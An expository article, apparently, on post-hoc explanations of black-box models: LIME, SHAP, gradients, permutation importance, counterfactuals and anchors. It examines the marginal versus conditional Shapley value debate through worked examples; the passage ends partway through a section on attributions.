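# What post-hoc explanations of black-box models explain, and how they should be evaluated

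## What is a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output, or why it behaves as it does in general. A separate procedure produces the account after training and leaves the model unchanged. Banks, hospitals and courts use models whose workings nobody can easily follow, and a research field called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning has developed to provide such explanations.

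In a 2022 critique of the field, the philosopher David Watson invents a patient to show why someone would want a post-hoc explanation. A highly accurate model diagnoses Jack with a rare disease, though he has no outward symptoms and does not match the usual profile. The treatment is aggressive and potentially dangerous. Jack and his doctor, Dr Jill, are both perplexed, and they ask the company that licenses the software why the model made this prediction. The company answers that they should accept it because the model is very accurate. That accuracy may be a reason to take the diagnosis seriously, but Jack and Dr Jill still don't know what in his record led to it.

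A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input is a list of d features, x₁ to x_d, such as heart rate, age and blood results, and the output might be the probability of a disease. Training adjusts the numbers inside f until its outputs match the known answers in a set of past cases as closely as possible. The model is a black box if people can observe its outputs but cannot readily follow the route from x to f(x). Sometimes the owner keeps that route secret, but often it is open to view and too long to follow. For example, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a deliberately small network to predict law students' grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights.

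A local explanation concerns the model's output for one input, while a global explanation concerns its behaviour over all inputs. Some methods are model-agnostic, meaning they only require running the model on chosen inputs, without access to its internals. All post-hoc methods take the black box as given, although some researchers would rather replace it with a model simple enough to read directly.

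### Surrogates and Shapley values

The most widely used methods are feature attributions, which score each input feature's importance to an output. One way to get these scores is to imitate the black box with a simpler surrogate model and read the scores off the surrogate. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imitate the black box only near a single input, because a function too complex to summarise as a whole may be roughly linear in a small region. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows.

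1. Redescribe x in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Each part can be present or absent.
2. Make a large number of variants of x, perhaps 5,000, by removing parts at random, and run f on every one.
3. Weight each variant z by its closeness to x, using π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
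4. Fit a linear model g, with a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients, to the weighted results. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here G is the set of candidate surrogates, z′ is the present-or-absent description of z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. If the model predicts that a patient has flu, the explanation might be a short list showing that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The choice of parts limits what the list can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that no selection of image patches could convey.

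Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take their numbers from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the model's output as the proceeds. Reveal the features of x one at a time and record how far the expected output moves as each appears. The size of each move depends on the order, so average over all possible orders. The result for feature i is its Shapley value:

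$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d features, and the value function v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose Jack's model used two features, heart rate and a blood marker. With neither known, the expected probability of disease is 0.02. With heart rate alone it is 0.10, with the marker alone 0.30, and with both 0.90. Heart rate adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.34. The marker adds 0.28 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.54. The two values sum to 0.88, the difference between 0.90 and 0.02.

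Lundberg and Lee require three properties: the values add up, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that, among attributions of this additive form, only Shapley values have all three. The proof does not specify v. Most models cannot run with features missing, so v depends on what replaces them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in the calculation.

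Computing Shapley values exactly is slow when there are many features, because d features have 2^d subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore show that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values used in SHAP if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's closeness weights with particular weights that favour very small and very large subsets.

### Gradients and shuffled features

Neural networks allow a shortcut, because the method used to compute gradients during training can also compute the gradient of an output with respect to the input. A gradient gives the rates at which an output changes as other quantities change. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image classifiers. It took the derivative of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel and displayed the absolute values (the largest across the colour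 channels) as a picture called a saliency map. This takes only one backward pass through the network. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is much less precise.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, and the single feature must be responsible. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because the function is flat there. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight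 line from x′ to x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), much as Shapley values do.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take f to be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁. Shapley values are computed by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time and averaging over both orders. The output changes only when the second feature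 is switched, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Permutation importance is older and describes the model as a whole. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman used it to measure how much each feature mattered to a forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree trains on a random part of the data. Breiman shuffled one feature's values among the cases left out of training, ran those cases through the trees again, and recorded how much the error rate rose. In data on 435 members of the US Congress, where the forest predicted party from 16 votes, shuffling one vote tripled the error. A forest that used only that vote did about as well as one that used all 16.

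A feature can have a high score without adding much of its own. In Breiman's diabetes data, adding the feature with the second-highest score to a model that already had the top feature reduced the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend the idea to any model by dividing the expected loss with the feature scrambled by the expected loss with it intact. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. Unlike LIME or SHAP, this calculation needs the true answers, because it measures what a feature contributes to accuracy.

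### Counterfactuals, rules and training examples

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. In the example that Wachter and colleagues use, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To find such an input x′, they hold the model fixed and minimise

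$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where y′ is the desired output and d measures distance from the original. They raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The nearest counterfactual depends on the choice of distance d. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school data, one black student had a grade average of 3.3, an entrance-exam score of 28.0 and a predicted result well below the mean. Under plain squared distance, the nearest input with an average prediction had a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and a different race. Under their preferred distance, which scales each feature by how much it typically varies and favours changing only a few, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5, and the race still changed. Both counterfactuals show that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual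 that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Rules describe what would keep the output the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, were worried that readers would carry a LIME weight over to cases where it does not hold. The word "not" may count as positive in "this movie is not bad" and as nothing of the sort elsewhere. An anchor is a set of conditions A, true of x, such that the model almost always gives the same output whenever they hold:

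$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr]\ge\tau$$

The left-hand side is the rule's precision over variants z of the input that satisfy A, and the threshold τ was 0.95 in their experiments. For the film review, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". The search starts from an empty rule, repeatedly adds the condition that raises the estimated precision most, and stops when the rule meets the threshold with high confidence. Among rules that meet it, the goal is to find the one with the widest coverage, meaning the share of variants to which the rule applies. Some anchors reveal flaws in the model. For one photograph, the anchor for a system that answers questions about images was the word "What", and the system replied "dog" to almost any question containing that word, including one about the floor.

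Explanation by training examples identifies past cases instead of features. The simplest version retrieves the training cases that the model represents as most similar to x. A more complex version estimates how f(x) would have changed if a given case had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without the case would show this, but it usually takes too much computation, so influence methods approximate the effect from gradients. For Jack, the result would be a handful of earlier patients whose records made the model more likely to predict his diagnosis.

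### Methods for language models

Researchers often explain language models by examining the network's internals or the model's own words. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's activations, the values its units take while it processes a text. If the probe can predict, for example, whether a sentence is in the past tense, that information is present in those activations, even if the network doesn't use it.

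A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers label a pattern, for example as "legal language", based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

A circuit is a part of the network that is thought to carry out a particular task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off its components, or replacing their activations with those from a different text, and checking whether the output changes as expected.

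A self-explanation is text that a language model generates to explain why it gave an answer. It fits the definition of a post-hoc explanation only loosely, because the same network generates both the answer and the explanation.

### The question behind the methods

Watson argues that all explanation methods are, more or less explicitly, after the answer to one question: why did model f give this output, as opposed to some alternative, for this input? A local explanation answers it for one input and a global explanation for all of them. He takes the question to be causal and borrows a test for answers from the philosopher James Woodward, who in 2003 set out minimal conditions for a causal explanation. Suppose that an account M explains an outcome Y by some variables X. Then:

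1. The generalisations in M are at least approximately accurate, and so are the observations that X = x and Y = y.
2. According to M, Y takes the value y under an intervention that sets X to x.
3. Some possible intervention would set X to a different value x′, and M correctly describes the different value y′ that Y would then take.

Here M is the explanation, and the black box is what it explains. Dr Jill could meet the conditions by copying Jack's record, lowering only the heart rate and running the model again. If the diagnosis disappears, heart rate was causally responsible for the model's output. Anchors bear most directly on the second condition and counterfactuals on the third. The conditions fit training examples and probes less well. For training examples, the imagined intervention is on the model's training data, and a probe involves no intervention.

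Developers use post-hoc explanations to debug models. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Auditors use explanations to check whether a model relies on information it should not. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, by examining a class of models that could approximate it. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors, assuming that at least one good approximation relied on them as much as COMPAS does.

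Scientists hope to learn about the subject matter. If the model has picked up an unknown marker of Jack's disease, Dr Jill would like to know what it is. A person affected by a decision may want grounds to contest it, or recourse, meaning a change that would bring a better result next time. Nearly everyone in the field also mentions trust. Lundberg and Lee write of "appropriate user trust", and the word "appropriate" matters because a good explanation of a bad model ought to make people trust it less.

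Watson makes three criticisms of existing methods. First, their developers require explanations to be faithful but don't specify whether to the model or to the process that produced the data. Second, almost all methods lack an estimate of how often they err, so their explanations are never put through a severe test, meaning one they would probably fail if they were false. Third, the methods compute a fixed explanation once, whereas a successful explanation is an exchange in which the person asking can follow up.

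## Does an explanation describe the model or the world the model predicts?

When Jack asks why the software diagnosed him with a rare disease, he could be asking about the software or about his body. He may want to know which entries in his record led to the diagnosis, or what physical condition gives him the disease, if he has it. Watson's first criticism is that developers don't specify which kind of question they are answering, and Watson traces some of the field's technical disputes to this omission.

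Causal questions about a model are unusually easy to answer. Scientists studying the world have to worry that past regularities may not continue, that an unmeasured factor may explain a correlation, and that nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the treatment. These problems don't arise for a fixed model that always returns the same output for the same input and takes little compute to run. Dr Jill's experiment with the heart rate in Jack's record is therefore easy to run and interpret.

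The same problems all arise again when she asks about Jack's body. Heart rate may only be a stand-in for some unmeasured process that causes the disease. If so, a drug that slows his heart would change the software's output without affecting the disease.

Even when a model predicts accurately, an explanation of it may not describe the world. Watson recalls a model for triaging pneumonia patients that predicted very well and gave patients with asthma a low probability of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra attention kept more of them alive. It would be correct to explain that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma itself makes pneumonia less dangerous would be wrong.

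### Two ways to leave a feature out

With Shapley values, the ambiguity sits in the value function v(S), the output when only the features in S are known. Write x_S for the known values and X_S̄ for the remaining features, which are left to vary. The two main candidates are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

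The marginal value function fills in the missing features from the whole dataset, while the conditional value function uses only cases that match the known features. If the only known feature is that a patient is pregnant, the marginal version makes about half of the completed records male, and the conditional version makes them all female. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two functions agree only when the features are independent.

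Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but computed marginal ones, because the conditional ones are hard to estimate. They justified the substitution by assuming that features are independent. Later researchers could either improve the approximation or change the definition.

Suppose the model is f = X₁, and a second feature, X₂, is an exact copy of X₁. Both are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

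| Value function | Nothing known | X₁ known | X₂ known | Both known | Shapley values (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The two versions differ only in the column where X₂ alone is known. The marginal version draws X₁ at random, so the expected output stays at 0. In the conditional version, X₂ = 1 implies X₁ = 1, so X₂ gets half of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

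Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this kind to argue for changing the definition. They distinguish a feature of the real object, such as Jack's actual heart rate, from the number typed into the model. Only the typed numbers cause the output. Setting a few of them by hand leaves the usual joint distribution of the rest unchanged, so the expected output is exactly the marginal value function. Calculating it requires no knowledge of how heart rate affects anything in the body. They therefore think that the SHAP software was right but its theoretical justification was wrong, and they wrote the paper partly to stop others from "improving" the software.

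In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) built better estimates of conditional Shapley values and warned that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. But they measured error as distance from the true conditional values, so someone who rejects the conditional definition can accept their results without agreeing that the marginal explanations are wrong.

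Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give a non-circular reason to want the conditional version. If the model's predicted probability equals the true probability p(y | x), the conditional value function becomes p(y | x_S), the true probability of the outcome given the known features, which no longer refers to the model.

They checked this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as their use of ecstasy or mushrooms. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

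Two models with the same outputs on all real cases therefore get the same conditional explanation, even if they compute those outputs differently. In the example above, f = X₁ and f = X₂ would get the same explanation. Janzing and colleagues would count that as a failure to explain the model. Frye and colleagues consider it a merit, because the explanation depends on the information in each feature and not on how the function is written.

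### Inputs that cannot occur

The best-known objection to the marginal approach concerns permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how that type of model extrapolates.

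To test how correlation between features affects their ranking, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all have a weight of 1, so they should tie. When the features were independent, the rankings from random forests, neural networks and linear models were all correct. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from the forests and networks placed those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

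The linear models ranked the features in the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that permutation importance in a linear model depends only on a feature's weight and spread, however correlated the features are. The problem arises only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, a combination they describe as very common.

This objection to permutation importance uses the process that generated the data as its standard. If a random forest behaves erratically for pregnant men, that is a fact about the model, and permutation importance reflects it accurately. But most people who ask whether a model relies on pregnancy are asking about the patients it will be used on, so the objection should worry even someone who cares only about the model.

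The issue is still under discussion. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) uses the same simulated data and three types of model to compare unrestricted shuffling with more restricted ways of generating new values.

Frye and colleagues found a similar problem with marginal Shapley values. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features, which were normally all near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features were at the opposite end from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless it gave the five largest values to those five features. The marginal explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time with very little noise in the data and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal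 calculation had spliced together parts of different cases and created new outliers, so it was comparing one outlier with many others.

Their experiment on sex is harder to judge. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The retrained network's overall marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

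Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide bias, but an auditor would want to know both the marginal and the conditional value. The marginal value of zero correctly shows that the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex, and the conditional value shows that its outputs are still related to sex through the other features.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate in practice. Calculating them requires knowing how the missing features vary given the known ones, for every subset of features, and this can rarely be read directly from the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared six classes of estimation method. The most accurate explanations generally came from methods that assumed nearly the right form for the data's distribution, which people seldom know outside a simulation.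 A conditional explanation therefore depends on a second model, of how the features vary together, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

### Credit scores and cancer genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are better in general. Their first case is a bank that refuses people loans. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

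That result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model with weight β_i on feature i, the marginal Shapley value is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's average. This is how much the model's score falls when someone sets the feature to its average. The case shows what marginal values are good for, but it is a weak test of which of the two versions is better. It also doesn't show whether an applicant who made these changes would actually become more likely to repay.

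Their second case comes from biology, where the model is used only to find out which genes matter. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. At every position in the ranked list, conditional values had recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values had, because conditional values assign credit to genes that the lasso dropped. Chen and colleagues also show that an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, can spread the credit without changing the value function.

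The same spreading produces an odd result in a third dataset, on 25,535 people in a US health survey. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it still received a conditional Shapley value, and the values of the other features shrank. So a conditional explanation depends on which unused features someone chooses to include. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

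Two imaginary cases show more clearly how the choice of explanation depends on its purpose. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) consider a court and a hospital with the same function and data. In both, the model returns its first feature and ignores a second, correlated one. In the court, the first feature is whether someone is a repeat offender and the second is race, and the defendant should learn that the model ignores race. In the hospital, the features are a high heart rate and obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. Here Michiels and colleagues want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

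Michiels and colleagues propose splitting each conditional Shapley value into a direct part and a part that comes through other features. In the earlier example with an exact copy, X₁'s 0.5 is all direct, while X₂'s 0.5 comes entirely through its link with X₁. This split is more informative than (0.5, 0.5) alone, although the direct parts no longer add up to the output. They also correct Chen and colleagues by pointing out that conditional values are true to the model and the data together, because f still appears in the formula. These values describe the data alone only if the model is perfect.

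Watson reaches much the same view as Chen and colleagues by drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that a question has no definite answer until its context, level of abstraction and purpose are fixed. Floridi's example is the question of whether there is beer in the fridge. Someone preparing for a party wants to know about this evening, while someone else may want to know whether the owner generally keeps beer there, so the correct answer can be yes for one and no for the other.

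In Jack's case, the context might be a suspicion that the software discriminates by race. The level is then the model, the purpose is an audit, and Watson recommends marginal measures. If Dr Jill instead trusts the software and hopes it has found an unknown marker of the disease, the level is Jack's body, the purpose is discovery, and Watson recommends conditional measures. On this view, Janzing and Aas were answering different questions, and neither method improves on the other.

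### A feature that helps without being informative

Suppressor variables complicate the pairing of marginal explanations with the model and conditional explanations with the world. A suppressor has no association with the quantity predicted but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model adjusts the reading for age, even though age alone does not help predict who has the disease.

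In the simplest case, the target Y and the feature X₂ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂, so it contains the target plus noise from X₂. The model f = X₁ + X₂ cancels the noise and recovers Y exactly.

| X₁ | X₂ | Output (equal to Y) | Marginal Shapley values (X₁, X₂) | Conditional Shapley values (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
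| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, X₁ = 2 is possible only if Y = 1, so X₁ alone determines Y. The conditional values give X₁ all the credit, but the marginal values show X₂ as evidence against the output.

In the second row, X₁ = 0 is equally likely with Y = 1 and Y = −1, and X₂ alone carries no information about Y, but together they determine Y. The conditional version therefore splits the credit evenly between them. The marginal version gives X₁ no credit, because 0 is its average value, and gives all of it to X₂. Both versions credit X₂ even though it is independent of Y.

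Haufe and colleagues rule this out with a criterion they call the statistical association property. A method has it if any feature that gets non-zero importance is statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\; X_j\not\perp Y$$

Here e_j is the importance of feature j, and the crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of". They report, based on proofs and on benchmarks with known answers, that many popular methods lack the property, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP.

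They also argue that the property is necessary for nearly everything people want from explanations, including checking models, making discoveries and choosing what to change in the world. They say all of these uses require facts about how the data arose, which current attribution methods do not supply. For example, if a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute, the attribution does not show whether the model uses the attribute because it carries information about job performance or to remove its influence from another feature, such as a test score.

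### Does fixing the purpose settle the matter?

Like Watson, Haufe and colleagues think that different people need different explanations, and the first step in their proposed development process is to find out what those people need to know. They disagree with Watson about whether existing methods can meet those needs.

Watson's position mostly holds for audits of the model. "Would the output change if this entry alone changed?" is a clear question, and marginal methods address it without any facts about the world. (Methods aimed at the model can still differ, because there is more than one such question.) Haufe and colleagues are right that an auditor can't learn from the answer why the hiring model uses the protected attribute or whether that is unfair, but this is a reason to ask a further question and doesn't make the first answer wrong.

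One of their own remarks shows how easy it is to confuse the two levels. They say that in the example with X₁ = Y − X₂, intervening on X₂ would not affect the model's output. This is true of an intervention in the world, where raising X₂ lowers X₁ by the same amount and the two changes cancel, but not of an intervention on the model's input, where someone can change X₂ and leave X₁ alone.

The statistical association property is also too strict for some purposes. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to find and remove unused features. In the example, a method with the property would give X₂ zero importance. If the developer then removed X₂, the model's predictions would be no better than chance whenever X₁ = 0, and its error rate would rise from zero to 25%.

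Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* a related problem with considering features one at a time. Suppose Y = X₁ · X₂, where both features are independent fair draws of +1 or −1. Each feature alone is independent of Y, so a method with the property must assign zero to both, although together they determine Y.

Haufe and colleagues do disagree with Watson about discovery, though, and they have the better case. Watson recommends conditional measures for Dr Jill's search for a marker, but conditional Shapley values can point her to X₂.

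Watson describes the two kinds of measure as tests of two null hypotheses, where X₋ⱼ stands for all the features other than X_j:

$$H_0^m:\;X_j\perp\{Y,X_{-j}\},\qquad H_0^c:\;X_j\perp Y\mid X_{-j}$$

Under the marginal hypothesis, X_j is independent of the target and the other features jointly. Under the conditional hypothesis, X_j adds no information about the target once the other features are known. The marginal hypothesis is logically stronger because it implies the conditional one but not vice versa, although Watson at one point calls the conditional one more restrictive.

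Both hypotheses are false for the suppressor X₂, so a good test of either would flag it. The statistical association property concerns a third hypothesis, that X_j is independent of Y when considered alone, which is true for X₂.

Watson's two hypotheses also don't correspond to the two kinds of Shapley value. In the exact-copy example, if the target is X₁ itself, the copy adds no information once X₁ is known. The conditional hypothesis is therefore true of the copy, but its conditional Shapley value is 0.5, and the marginal hypothesis is false of it, but its marginal Shapley value is 0. The words "marginal" and "conditional" mean different things in the two settings, so someone choosing a method by its name could easily choose the wrong one.

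### Conditional does not mean causal

Conditional values reflect how features vary together, not what would happen if someone changed one of them. In the hospital case, obesity gets credit because it is correlated with heart rate. It would get the same credit if a high heart rate caused obesity, or if a third condition caused both, and in either case losing weight might not help the patient's heart.

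Watson's later paper, *Rational Shapley Values* (2022), separates the two ideas by distinguishing three ways to draw the missing features. The first two use the marginal and conditional distributions. The third uses the do-operator, do(X = x), which stands for setting X to x from outside and so cutting it off from its usual causes. It then draws the missing features as they would turn out after that change in the world.

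Watson still recommends marginal values for questions about the model. For questions about the world, Watson now suggests conditional values when the causal relations are unknown or don't apply, as with the pixels of an image. For discovery and planning, Watson recommends the do-operator, because a conditional approach "fails to distinguish between correlation and causation". This replaces the earlier advice to use conditional measures for discovery.

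Many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional" because they describe interventions on the model's inputs. The name can mislead, because do-operator Shapley values describe interventions on the real features. The two can differ when f = X₁ and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. If X₁ causes X₂ in the world, setting X₂ does not change X₁, and the do-operator values are (1, 0). If X₂ causes X₁, they are (0.5, 0.5). The data are identical in both cases, so we could not tell which answer is right from any amount of data on these two features.

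The choice also matters on real data. Watson fitted a linear model that predicts disease progression to records of 442 people with diabetes, and looked at the patients with the worst predictions. Total cholesterol had fairly large values under the marginal version but values close to zero under the other two, because it is closely correlated with other cholesterol measurements. In a model of the COMPAS reoffending score, race had higher values with the do-operator than with the marginal version, which picks up only direct effects. That difference depends on Watson's assumption that race, age and sex come causally before the other features.

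Even the do-operator doesn't remove the suppressor when the calculation uses the model's output. Martin and Haufe show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose, so a high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which someone could take to mean that a carbohydrate-rich breakfast protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe find that an existing version of Shapley values that uses the do-operator produces the same misleading result.

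Their own method, cc-Shapley, observes the feature under study and intervenes on the features that form its context. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates have no relation to diabetes when somebody sets the glucose level from outside, so they get zero credit. Glucose gets the credit for becoming a better indicator of diabetes once the carbohydrates are known.

Applying all four versions to the suppressor example, with X₁ = Y − X₂, gives the following Shapley values for (X₁, X₂):

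| Version | At X₁ = 2, X₂ = −1 | At X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Do-operator, on the model's output | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| cc-Shapley | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

Only cc-Shapley assigns the suppressor zero in both cases. As a result, its values in the last column add up to 0.5 although the output is 1, so they no longer divide up the model's output, which is what most people expect Shapley values to do.

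It also needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which. Martin and Haufe could draw one for breakfast and glucose, and they used a published one for a real protein dataset. They acknowledge that a valid graph is usually hard to obtain and often requires expert knowledge. Dr Jill is unlikely to have one for a rare disease, and much of what she hoped to learn from the explanation is what the graph would contain.

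## Which question about the model does each method answer?

Explanations that describe the model rather than the world can still answer different questions about it. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (a loan) if the applicant's income is at least 50 and their debt is at most 20, both in thousands of pounds, and 0 (a refusal) otherwise. It refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 30. Four of the methods described earlier explain the refusal as follows.

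| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change when a feature changes very slightly? | 0 for both features |
| Anchor | What is enough to guarantee a refusal? | Income below 50 |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would get the loan? | Income of 50 and debt of 20 |
| Shapley values | How much did each feature contribute to the difference from an approved applicant with income 60 and debt 10? | −0.5 each |

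All four answers are correct. The gradient is zero because a tiny change in income or debt still leads to a refusal. An income below 50 guarantees a refusal whatever the debt, and a debt above 20 guarantees one whatever the income, so the counterfactual has to change both. The Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can switch from the approved applicant's values to the refused applicant's. In either order, the first switch takes the output from 1 to 0 and the second changes nothing, so each feature gets −0.5.

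These answers can mislead when someone uses them for a different question. The applicant might take the Shapley value for income as advice to earn more, but with an income of 60 and a debt of 30 the model would still refuse. The zero gradient doesn't mean income is irrelevant, and the anchor doesn't mean an income of 50 would be enough. The Shapley values also depend on which applicant is used for comparison. If that applicant was refused with an income of 60 and a debt of 30, both Shapley values are zero.

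### What attributions reveal about nearby inputs

The loan model's output jumps at a threshold, but smooth models have the same problem. For example, if f(x) = 4 − x², the output is 3 at the input x = 1 and −5 at the baseline x = 3. If attributions have to add up to the difference in output, x must get +8 because it is the only feature. Yet the slope at x = 1 is −2, so raising x slightly would lower the output.

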